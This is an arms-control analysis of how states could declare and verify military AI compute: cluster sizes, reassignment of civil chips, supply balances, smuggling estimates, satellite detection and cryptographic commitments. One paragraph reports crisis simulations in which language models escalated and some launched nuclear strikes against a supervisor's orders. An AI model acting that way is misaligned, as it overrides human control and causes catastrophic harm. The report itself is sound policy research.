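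A total also doesn't show how concentrated the compute is. The invented state's largest cluster has 20,000 H100-equivalents and could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the state linked all five clusters and lost 30 percent of their speed, it could perform about 1.1 × 10^26. A rival that knows only the national total of 50,000 can calculate an upper limit of 1.6 × 10^26, but can't tell which of the two lower figures is closer to what the state could achieve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that linking clusters also weakens any rule that exempts small ones.

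Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, are more hopeful about compute as a measure of military risk. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they propose monitoring the compute behind military AI and leaving the rest of the industry alone. They think general limits on compute are too contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and competitiveness, and that a limit on military systems could avoid much of that harm. Their case depends on the hypothesis that compute correlates more closely with specific dangers in military AI than in AI generally. They propose experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning, but have not run them.

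Some evidence in the same paper points the other way. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. A 2025 study found similar behavior in twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These were simulations, so they are weak evidence about real command systems. But no army had to train these models, and the danger came from the role they were given, which a chip count can't measure.

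Fujimoto and Benz also discuss objections to arms control in general. One is that openness can expose a state's weaknesses to its enemies, as Coe and Vaynman argue. Another is that an agreement may make war more likely if it weakens the balance of power that kept the peace. They give most space to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have negotiated for decades without agreeing on formal verification. Biology involves many governments and companies, the ability to do the research has spread worldwide, and most of the work has civilian uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder still, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

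The comparison is fair for software, but less so for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Outsiders could watch that supply chain far more easily than they could watch the world's biology laboratories. But the civilian uses are just as big a problem for chips, and they affect the defense total directly.

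### Civil chips on loan to the military

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents in its defense total and 2 million in civil data centers. If it reassigns 5 percent of the civil chips to the military, its defense compute doubles:

0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000.

An ownership or tenancy rule would require the state to add those chips to its next report, which could be six months away. Nothing has to move in the meantime, so neither a satellite nor a power meter would show the change. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice before chips are transferred, but a change of user on a machine that stays put might not count as a transfer.

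A stock of 2 million is realistic for a country. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, owners in China hold 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Five percent of China's chips would be 56,000, although many are slower than an H100. An equal ceiling also favors the state with more civil compute. If two states each accept 100,000 defense H100-equivalents, one may still have ten times as much civil compute to draw on in a crisis. The state with less would be right to worry, and would probably ask for a lower ceiling for its rival or a limit on the whole national stock.

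A ceiling on the whole stock would close the gap, but it would put a country's AI industry under an arms control limit. A milder remedy is to leave the civil stock unlimited and require each state to report its size alongside the defense total. Neither side could then claim surprise at the size of the other's reserve. Each side could also promise to announce any large reassignment within a few days. A state preparing to cheat would break that promise, but if a rival's intelligence service learned that the military had taken over a civil data center without announcing it, there would be fewer innocent explanations and a stronger case for alarm.

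Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways to evade a limit on large-scale AI work: using declared clusters for undeclared work and leaving some clusters undeclared. Reassigning an inspected civil data center to defense work is an example of the first. If civil sites already have auditors and meters, those will detect the reassignment even though the defense total does not reveal it. A defense ceiling therefore works best as part of an agreement that covers civil compute much more strictly.

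### How long the others have to respond

When prevention is imperfect, an agreement has to rely on the response window, the time a state has to act after its rival starts to cheat. Gan explains most clearly how growth in compute shortens this window. He considers a hypothetical pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind.

If the leader halted alone, the follower would catch up in 12 months. This is longer than the six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes. In a mutual pause neither side makes progress, but Gan assumes that each side's compute keeps doubling every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A follower that waits before it cheats therefore starts with more chips and catches up faster.

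| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (expected findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a bargaining game. In Gan's units, a state gets 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 if it gets caught and both go back to racing. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of getting caught within the window reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. If monitors find violations at an average rate of m per month, they catch a cheat within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w to reach 32 percent.

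Monitoring also costs money, at 27 for each finding per month. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither side will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings per month. At that level, the window has to be at least 6.89 months long. Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two sides can no longer sustain voluntary cooperation.

These numbers describe an invented scenario. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrations, not estimates. He takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments. The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. It would be month 10.9 if either compute doubled every three months or the leader needed two months to restart its program after a warning.

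The model also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule at month 36. Month 18.9 is therefore a poor forecast, but the reason the window shrinks is more general. As long as compute keeps growing, a state that keeps the same lead over its rival has less and less time to react.

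The model has two discouraging implications for a defense total. A secret program that runs on chips already in the declared total doesn't change the total, so the report adds nothing to m. And if the cheating state buys new chips and honestly declares them, a report every six months could come too late. By about month 23 of the pause, a program that started just after one report would catch up before the next.

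The program also doesn't need to be large. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. If the leader had 2 million H100-equivalents, that would be 34,000, which is less than the invented state's defense total. A follower with worse methods would need more. Many governments would probably reject a ceiling low enough to block such a program.

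A ceiling could still help in one situation, where auditors watch the civil sector so closely that a program can be hidden only inside the defense clusters. In Gan's model, the window shrinks because the cheating side's compute grows. If a ceiling kept defense compute fixed, a program confined to it would have no more chips in year two than at the start, so compute growth would no longer shorten the window, though better algorithms still would. This is a reasonable argument for a ceiling, but it depends almost entirely on how well the auditors do their work.

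### What a total is worth without a ceiling

A government can also declare its total without accepting a ceiling or inspections. Arms control specialists would call this a confidence-building measure. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defense and strategy, describes such measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that neither starts a war by accident. It classes the US-China AI dialogue as one because the dialogue has no enforcement or verification.

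The best-known examples come from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A 1972 agreement set rules for encounters between their navies. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act began a series of European agreements that led to the Vienna Document of 2011, under which states share information about their armed forces. Declaring a defense total most resembles the Vienna Document, because both are routine exchanges of data rather than emergency channels.

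If a state can lie without consequences, a declared total that nobody can check is worthless, because a state with something to hide would report the same figure as an honest one. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to have 50,000 or 200,000 defense H100-equivalents, and the rival declares 50,000. An honest state with 50,000 would always declare that figure, so how much the declaration should change the analyst's estimate depends on how likely a state with 200,000 would be to make the same claim.

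| Chance that a state with 200,000 would declare 50,000 | Analyst's new probability of 200,000 | Analyst's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 125,000 |
| 50% | 33% | 100,000 |
| 20% | 17% | 75,000 |

The declaration doesn't change the estimate in the top row. It lowers the estimates in the lower rows because a lie of that size is risky. Hiding 150,000 H100-equivalents from satellites and spies is difficult, and discovery would be embarrassing and might end the agreement. A lie about 2,000 would be much safer. A declaration alone therefore doesn't solve the harder problem of hidden clusters. An unverified total can calm fears of a huge secret buildup, but it is nearly useless for ruling out the few hundred chips that MIRI's line would require.

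Calming fears of a buildup is worthwhile because planners who don't know what a rival has tend to prepare for the worst. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* argues that rigid, worst-case assumptions on both sides encourage dangerous policies. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a 2026 opinion column in The Korea Times, says the two governments' talks should aim "to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration". A defense total would reveal less than the column's subject, which is what each side fears from AI and how it manages the risk, but it would be useful for the same reason.

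The burden on the declaring state is also fairly low. Baker and colleagues observe that declaring who owns compute is less directly useful to rivals than declaring what the compute is doing. A non-binding measure is also quicker to adopt. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that governments are turning to such measures partly because treaties have become hard to conclude, and that in the United States they don't need approval from Congress. CNAS (2021) proposed non-binding measures for military AI, including standards for sharing information and giving notice, but conceded that they would not solve every problem.

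War on the Rocks adds that regular exchanges can give early warning because a departure from the expected pattern stands out. If a state reports its total every six months for four years and then misses a report, its rival learns something even without a new number. When China stopped reporting its civil plutonium, the missing reports served as a signal in roughly this way.

Reporting also gets governments into the habit of exchanging information, since two ministries that share figures have to agree on units and name officials to answer questions. The plan from Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and bring in the full limits later. If governments negotiate a ceiling, a few years of declared totals would give them a starting point, though a state that expects a ceiling has a reason to inflate its early figures to get a higher one.

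The main weakness of confidence-building measures is that a state can drop them without penalty. Russia stopped sharing data under the Vienna Document in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, when its neighbors had most reason to want the data. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives similar examples from China in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Beijing suspended several military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, China's military did not take a call from the US defense secretary on a line set up for crises. A state would probably stop reporting its defense total in the same circumstances.

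Kimmel also doubts that China wants this openness. He thinks Beijing may see proposals to declare compute, such as Plan A, as a covert way to contain its rise. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China seems to be racing for parity rather than negotiating while behind. Declaring totals without a ceiling partly avoids this objection because it doesn't limit either side's compute, but the side that is behind would still have to reveal how far behind it is.

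A rival could misread even an honest defense total. War on the Rocks' article on competition and stability describes a Sino-American crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a disputed area to reassure the other side. The Chinese team became alarmed because it thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and less vulnerable. Similarly, if a state's total fell from 100,000 to 60,000 because it had retired old chips, a suspicious rival might conclude that it had hidden 40,000 in civil data centers. A one-sentence explanation sent with the figure would not settle the matter, but it would give the rival a specific claim to check.

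## Checking that nothing was left out

A state's declared total can be wrong because the state miscounted the chips in the clusters it included or because it left clusters out. Inspectors can catch a miscount by visiting a declared cluster and counting its chips. Checking that a declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves no cluster out, is much harder, because inspectors would have to establish that no other defense cluster exists, and visits to declared sites can't show that.

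A rival that searches for clusters on its own can prove a declaration false only by finding more defense compute than the state declared, because the declared total may already include any smaller amount. The compute it finds is therefore a minimum for the true total. To set a maximum, the rival has to work out how many chips the state could have obtained and how many of those are in civil hands.

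Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focus mostly on known facilities. Six of the eight would track chip production, for example, but only two include measures against illegal chip trade. Completeness depends on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. If tracking worked perfectly, one search at the start of the agreement would be enough, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

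### The supply balance

Tracking chips allows a simple piece of bookkeeping:

defense total = produced + imported − exported − retired − civil stock

Every term is in H100-equivalents and runs from an agreed start date.

| Term | What it covers | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | Accelerators finished on the state's territory | Chip designers, and the factories that make and package the chips |
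| Imported | Accelerators that enter the country, alone or inside servers | Customs services at both ends, and foreign sellers |
| Exported | Accelerators that leave, including those bound for the state's own companies abroad | Customs services at both ends, and the sellers |
| Retired | Accelerators that their owners have destroyed | Owners and recyclers |
| Civil stock | Everything in the country that no defense body owns or rents, including unsold and undelivered chips | Cloud companies, server makers, distributors |

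If the ministry has clusters abroad, the checker must add back the chips in them, since customs will have recorded those chips as exports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rough version of the same calculation. It would compare a region's imports of AI hardware with the needs of its declared facilities, and treat a surge far above those needs as a sign of a violation.

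The table describes a hypothetical state with 2 million H100-equivalents in civil hands and a declared defense total of 100,000. For each term, it gives an invented estimate and the errors a rival might make with only public data and with access to the state's sales and customs records.

| Term | Estimate | Error, public data | Error, with the state's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 300,000 | ± 60,000 | ± 6,000 |
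| Imported | 2,100,000 | ± 210,000 | ± 42,000 |
| Exported | 100,000 | ± 20,000 | ± 2,000 |
| Retired | 200,000 | ± 100,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Civil stock | 2,000,000 | ± 200,000 | ± 40,000 |
| Left for defense | 100,000 | ± 313,000 | ± 62,000 |

The last row assumes that the errors are independent and partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Using public data, the rival could not rule out that the state had no defense compute, or four times what it declared. With the state's records, the range narrows to between 38,000 and 162,000. To get within 10,000, the rival would need to know imports and the civil stock to within about 0.2 percent each, and retirements to within about 2 percent.

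A state's deliberate errors don't cancel out. A state that wanted to hide defense chips would overstate its civil stock and its retirements and understate its imports. If every error in the right-hand column went in that direction, they would add up to 110,000, which is more than the declared total. The rule that broken chips count until both parties accept their destruction prevents most overstatement of retirements. The civil stock is the largest subtraction, so the balance is only as reliable as the audit of civil data centers.

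The delay between a chip's sale and its installation is another source of error. Epoch AI notes that chip companies book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker, and that installation can come weeks or months later. If a state imports a million H100-equivalents a year and the delay averages six weeks, about 115,000 are awaiting installation at any given time. Someone has to count these too, because a ministry could otherwise keep claiming that missing chips are still on the way.

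Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the missing 50,000 at roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. Comparing deliveries with stock on site revealed a gap as large as a whole defense total, but it could not show where the chips had gone, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

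### What the public figures account for

The best public figures are from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company in data that run to the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million.

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, which would be 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. It separately estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave owns 852,000 H100-equivalents and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000, which brings the sum to 15.7 million.

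Of the 4.5 million chips left over, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to everyone else. According to Epoch AI, the others include dozens of small cloud companies, government-sponsored projects, firms that buy their own machines, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Some of these chips may belong in a defense total, since some national laboratories design nuclear weapons. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, and they treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound may be low enough to rule out a secret program on the scale of the biggest companies, but it is ten times a defense total of 100,000 chips.

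The figures are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in late 2026 that installed computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would put the world stock near 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Shipments of Google's own chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. If the share of the stock without a known owner stays the same, the unexplained amount will grow with the stock, while a declared defense total may not grow. The search for sites has continued, and Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 by August 2026.

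The problem is worst for the country with the most chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That share of the 20.2 million is about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, so a 1 percent error in counting the American stock would be larger than a defense total of 100,000.

### How much a state's own records would help

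Five companies own most of the world's compute, so the accounts of a few firms would be enough to establish most of the American civil stock. CoreWeave's disclosures suggest how precise such estimates could be. Before going public, it told regulators that it ran 250,000 processors on 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and it published its power capacity every quarter afterwards. Epoch AI used those disclosures and Nvidia's sales mix to estimate the fleet a year later at 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, it calculated that such a fleet should earn $4.9 billion in rental income, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Purchase records would be better still, but the many small owners publish nothing of the kind.

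Customs records can miss chips that arrive inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers semiconductors of every kind. In 2023 the United States reported importing $40 billion of chips, or 3 percent of world imports. Those imports and domestic production together account for only half of the chips Americans use. Much of the other half probably arrives inside phones, computers and servers. Accelerators also usually cross the border inside servers, so a customs declaration is useful to the balance only if it lists what the server contains.

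A rival also has to believe the records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other enforces the rules properly at home. Nvidia's legal sales to China are on the books of an American company, so the United States could check that part of a Chinese declaration without asking China. China has no similar way to check the American stock. Its best outside source would be the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but Taiwan has little reason to share TSMC's records with China. A workable agreement would probably have to give a neutral body access to those records.

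### Why chips can be counted at the factory

TSMC's position also makes a chip balance realistic. Besides making almost all advanced logic chips, the company does the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator's silicon to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative with comparable scale or yield. A monitor could therefore follow every new accelerator from a small number of factories through testing and packaging to the building where its owner installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose a presumption against any transfer outside the monitored system and a halt to production at any factory that monitors can't track.

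Declared chip totals can also be checked against the components used to make the chips. Epoch AI tracks the leading chip designers' use of silicon wafers, packaging wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Each accelerator model needs a fixed amount of each, so Epoch AI calculates component use from chip sales and compares it with industry estimates of supply. An undeclared batch of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about half a percent of the 2025 world stock, too little to stand out in estimates built from public data. It should stand out in the factories' own records, because the packaged wafers and memory would not match the declared chips.

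Unlike searching for hidden sites, tracking chips from the factory doesn't get much weaker as the agreement's threshold falls. Every chip passes through the same factories whether it ends up in a cluster of a hundred or a hundred thousand. But theft in transit gets easier when a violator needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that secret chip factories, which they consider infeasible for frontier chips today, become more plausible once older and simpler chips are enough.

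### Smuggled, domestic and older chips

Smuggling brings chips into a country without entering them in its customs records, so the balance comes out even although the extra chips are in a cluster there. The largest known flow goes to China, in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI estimated its size in two ways. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted according to indictments and press reports, then scales up for undetected cases, assuming that investigators find between 10 and 80 percent. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one moves. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

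The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 online listings from three Chinese marketplaces. These implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Uncertainty about smuggling alone is large enough to prevent anyone from confirming that a Chinese defense total is complete. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. That range is 175,000 wide, while the range for smuggling is 1.3 million wide, or thirteen times a defense total of 100,000.

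Trade statistics can reveal some of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be innocent, since two customs services can differ in how they record goods that pass through a third place. But the comparison requires no cooperation from either country, and an agreement could make it routine.

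An agreement between Washington and Beijing might reduce smuggling if it also relaxed export controls, because tighter rules caused part of the recent increase. But it would also create a new motive for smuggling, since a state under a compute ceiling has a reason to want unrecorded chips.

**Domestic production** is harder to check because no foreign seller or customs officer has a record of an accelerator that a Chinese company makes in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's AI compute, measured by rated speed. The two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that CNAS averaged differ by more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.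 Only monitors at the Chinese factories could narrow that gap much, although records from foreign memory makers would put a rough limit on Huawei's possible output as long as it depends on them.

Chips bought before the agreement have to enter the balance as a declared opening figure, and nobody monitored those purchases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Nvidia's chips only from 2022, Google's from 2023 and other designers' from 2024, mainly because more information is available for recent years. Epoch AI adds that rapid growth makes earlier sales a small part of the total. For example, if sales grow 2.5 times a year, chips sold more than two years ago make up about 16 percent of everything sold (1 ÷ 2.5²), and those sold more than four years ago under 3 percent.

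Growth makes an old hidden stock a smaller share of the total without shrinking the stock. If a ministry left out 50,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, it still has them two years later. They eventually wear out, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical chip lasts three to six years. Confidence in the balance should therefore improve with time if the monitoring of new chips holds. In the first few years, which may matter most, the rival has to rely on finding hidden sites directly.

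### What satellites can find

Analysts recognize an AI data center from above mainly by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Epoch AI usually starts with news, permits and company documents, then uses satellite images to date the construction. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers to estimate the whole site's power capacity, which is typically about 1.3 times that of the computing equipment.

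Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, yet it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a small building therefore stands out, but less so as the cluster gets smaller.

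| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size American businesses |

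The direct evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers in images. It found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had so few small facilities and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real threshold could be well below 10. The sample also included only facilities that were already known. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they say that if a state actively conceals its sites, others can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide.

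As chips improve, clusters with more computing capacity can also stay under the 10-megawatt line. By Epoch AI's power estimates, 10 megawatts of computing equipment could include about 6,800 H100s, or enough B200s to match about 11,000 H100s.

Heat and electricity help more with confirming a site than with finding one. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is hard to mask. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a vendor's account of its own work, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit at a data center in Vineland. The rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so the 50-megawatt unit was not yet running. A drone needs airspace access, which a rival won't grant over a military site. A cold building could still matter, because the model counting rule includes idle chips in a defense total.

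Electricity records would show a constant 10-megawatt load, but such loads are common. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records also belong to power companies, and a foreign government can't simply ask for them. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but they expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

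### Small clusters and existing bases

A capable rival could probably find three of the invented state's clusters, which hold 42,000 of its 50,000 H100-equivalents. It would be very unlikely to find the naval laboratory's 6,000 or the supply depot's 2,000 from above. A gap of that size would be tolerable, but it could be much larger in a state that spread the same total across ten clusters of 5,000, none of them above Koopmanschap and Barten's line. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centers below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute", even in the United States, where permits and local news are public. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) labels the figures on AI clusters as lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

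Finding a building also doesn't show whether its chips belong in the defense total. Epoch AI acknowledges, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it.

The 10-megawatt claim depends on cooling equipment looking out of place, which it may not on a large existing military base where other buildings have their own chillers and generators. Koopmanschap and Barten give no separate figure for bases, and their limit is probably too optimistic there. But bases are limited in number, and foreign analysts already watch them and have years of old images for comparison. New cooling equipment is therefore more likely to attract attention on a known base than at an unremarkable industrial park. The hardest case is a modest cluster that replaces older computers in an existing hall, where the power and cooling were already in place.

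Where satellites cannot detect a site, the rival depends on people. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their main layers of verification, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The first three can provide evidence about hidden sites as well as declared ones, and none requires new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues point to the rewards that American regulators pay for reports of securities fraud, including $83 million to three informants in one case against Merrill Lynch. Staff at a signals-intelligence cluster are a much less promising source because they are few, their government has vetted them, and it would treat their disclosures as espionage.

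Intelligence agencies are the remaining check. They will look for undeclared clusters whether or not an agreement exists, and they may well find some that no balance or satellite would reveal. But Baker and colleagues note that third parties have trouble verifying what an agency reports, and a government that accused its rival on such evidence would often have to choose between proving the charge and protecting the source.

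## Checking sites without learning what they do

Outside evidence leaves the burden of proof on the accuser. The declaring state can take on part of that burden by making a sealed record of its sites, which cryptographers call a commitment. The record hides its contents, and the state can't alter it but can later open it one site at a time. If two rivals made these records from the start, they could move in stages from a total that nobody can check to one that they can.

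| Stage | What the declaring state does | What the rival can then confirm |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Declares its total and hands over sealed site entries and sealed lists of chip serial numbers | The state can't rewrite these records later |
| Every report | Proves that the sealed counts add up to the total | The records agree with the total |
| Sampled visits | Opens a few entries, chosen at random, and lets inspectors count | Those entries match the chips on site |
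| Monitoring | Accepts devices that track what the chips do | Roughly how the state uses the chips |

A state that stops at the second stage reveals no address and no site's size.

### What must be ready on the first day

Some of this evidence must be created in advance to be convincing. Chips need identifiers from the start, so that an inspector who later finds a chip in a military building can ask the state to show that its serial number is on a sealed list. Baker and colleagues want these identifiers to be hard to forge. They expect chips made before an agreement to be a problem, though inspectors might trace many of them retroactively.

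Records also need dates. A seal that the rival receives today proves that the state had settled on its contents by today. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) shows how to prove the earliest date an entry could have been prepared. The rival supplies a random number and the state includes it in the entry, so the state can't have prepared the entry before that number existed. If each signed filing also covers a digest of the previous one, each one commits the state to all the earlier ones. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) argues that such early records could greatly increase confidence in later checks, because a state could show where a particular item had been over the years.

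The site entries also have to be written before a visit is due, because a state could otherwise fit them to what the inspectors were about to see. An entry for a cluster would need to give its location, the number, type and serial numbers of its chips, and the rooms that belong to it.

### Seals that add up

The simplest seal uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short string called a digest. Computing a digest is easy, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from it or find a second text with the same digest. The state writes "12,000 chips" followed by a long random number, and gives its rival only the digest. To open the seal, the state reveals the text, and the rival recomputes the digest to check that it matches. The random number prevents the rival from discovering the chip count early by computing digests for every plausible count until one matches.

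Hash digests can't be added together, so they can't show that site counts sum to a total. Pedersen commitments can. The two sides first agree on two public elements, g and h, of a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy and recovering an exponent is infeasible. For a site with v chips, the state picks a secret random number r and seals the count as

C = g^v × h^r.

In this example, a state has 50,000 chips at three sites. The random numbers are shortened for readability; real ones have more than 70 digits.

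| Site | Chips | Secret random number | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 417 | g^12,000 × h^417 |
| B | 30,000 | 905 | g^30,000 × h^905 |
| C | 8,000 | 268 | g^8,000 × h^268 |
| All three multiplied | 50,000 | 1,590 | g^50,000 × h^1,590 |

The rival receives the three seals as meaningless strings. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the seals is a seal of the sum. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses the same product to combine measurements of a writer's behavior. The state then reveals the total, 50,000, and the sum of its random numbers, 1,590. The rival computes g^50,000 × h^1,590 and checks that it equals the product. If the state had sealed 13,000 for site A, the check would fail.

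The seals hide the counts permanently. For any count, exactly one random number would produce a given seal, so the seal alone reveals nothing about the count, however powerful a rival's computers become. One of Daley's worries is that a rival will store reports and analyze them again with better AI, but doing this with the seals alone would not reveal the counts.

The guarantee against tampering is weaker, because it assumes that nobody knows the exponent linking h to g. A state that knew this exponent could open any seal to any number. The two governments should therefore derive h together on the first day, from a public text that neither controls. A large quantum computer could find the exponent. Old seals would then still hide their contents but would no longer bind the state to the numbers it had sealed.

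The state also has to use new random numbers for every report. Otherwise an unchanged site would have the same seal in January and July, and the rival would see which entries had changed.

### Why range proofs are needed

Multiplying seals leaves a loophole, because a sealed number can be negative. Suppose the state has a fourth site with 20,000 chips and wants to keep its public total at 50,000. It seals the fourth site truthfully and adds an entry of −20,000 for a fifth site that doesn't exist. The product of the seals still matches the declared total. If the rival finds the fourth site, the state can open a true entry for it, and visits to all four real sites would find nothing wrong, because the only false entry is for the fifth.

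A range proof closes this loophole by showing the rival that a sealed number lies between zero and an agreed maximum, without revealing anything else about it. *Investcoin* (2017), a design for private investments, includes such a test because the party making the seals may be malicious. A state that wants to hide 20,000 chips then has to report too few chips at real sites or leave a site out.

These proofs take very little computing. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which software agents prove facts about private data to one another. On one ordinary cloud processor, proving that a hidden number stays below a limit took 6.2 milliseconds, checking the proof took 1 millisecond, and the proof was 608 bytes long. One proof from each of 40 sites would total about 24 kilobytes and take about 40 milliseconds to check.

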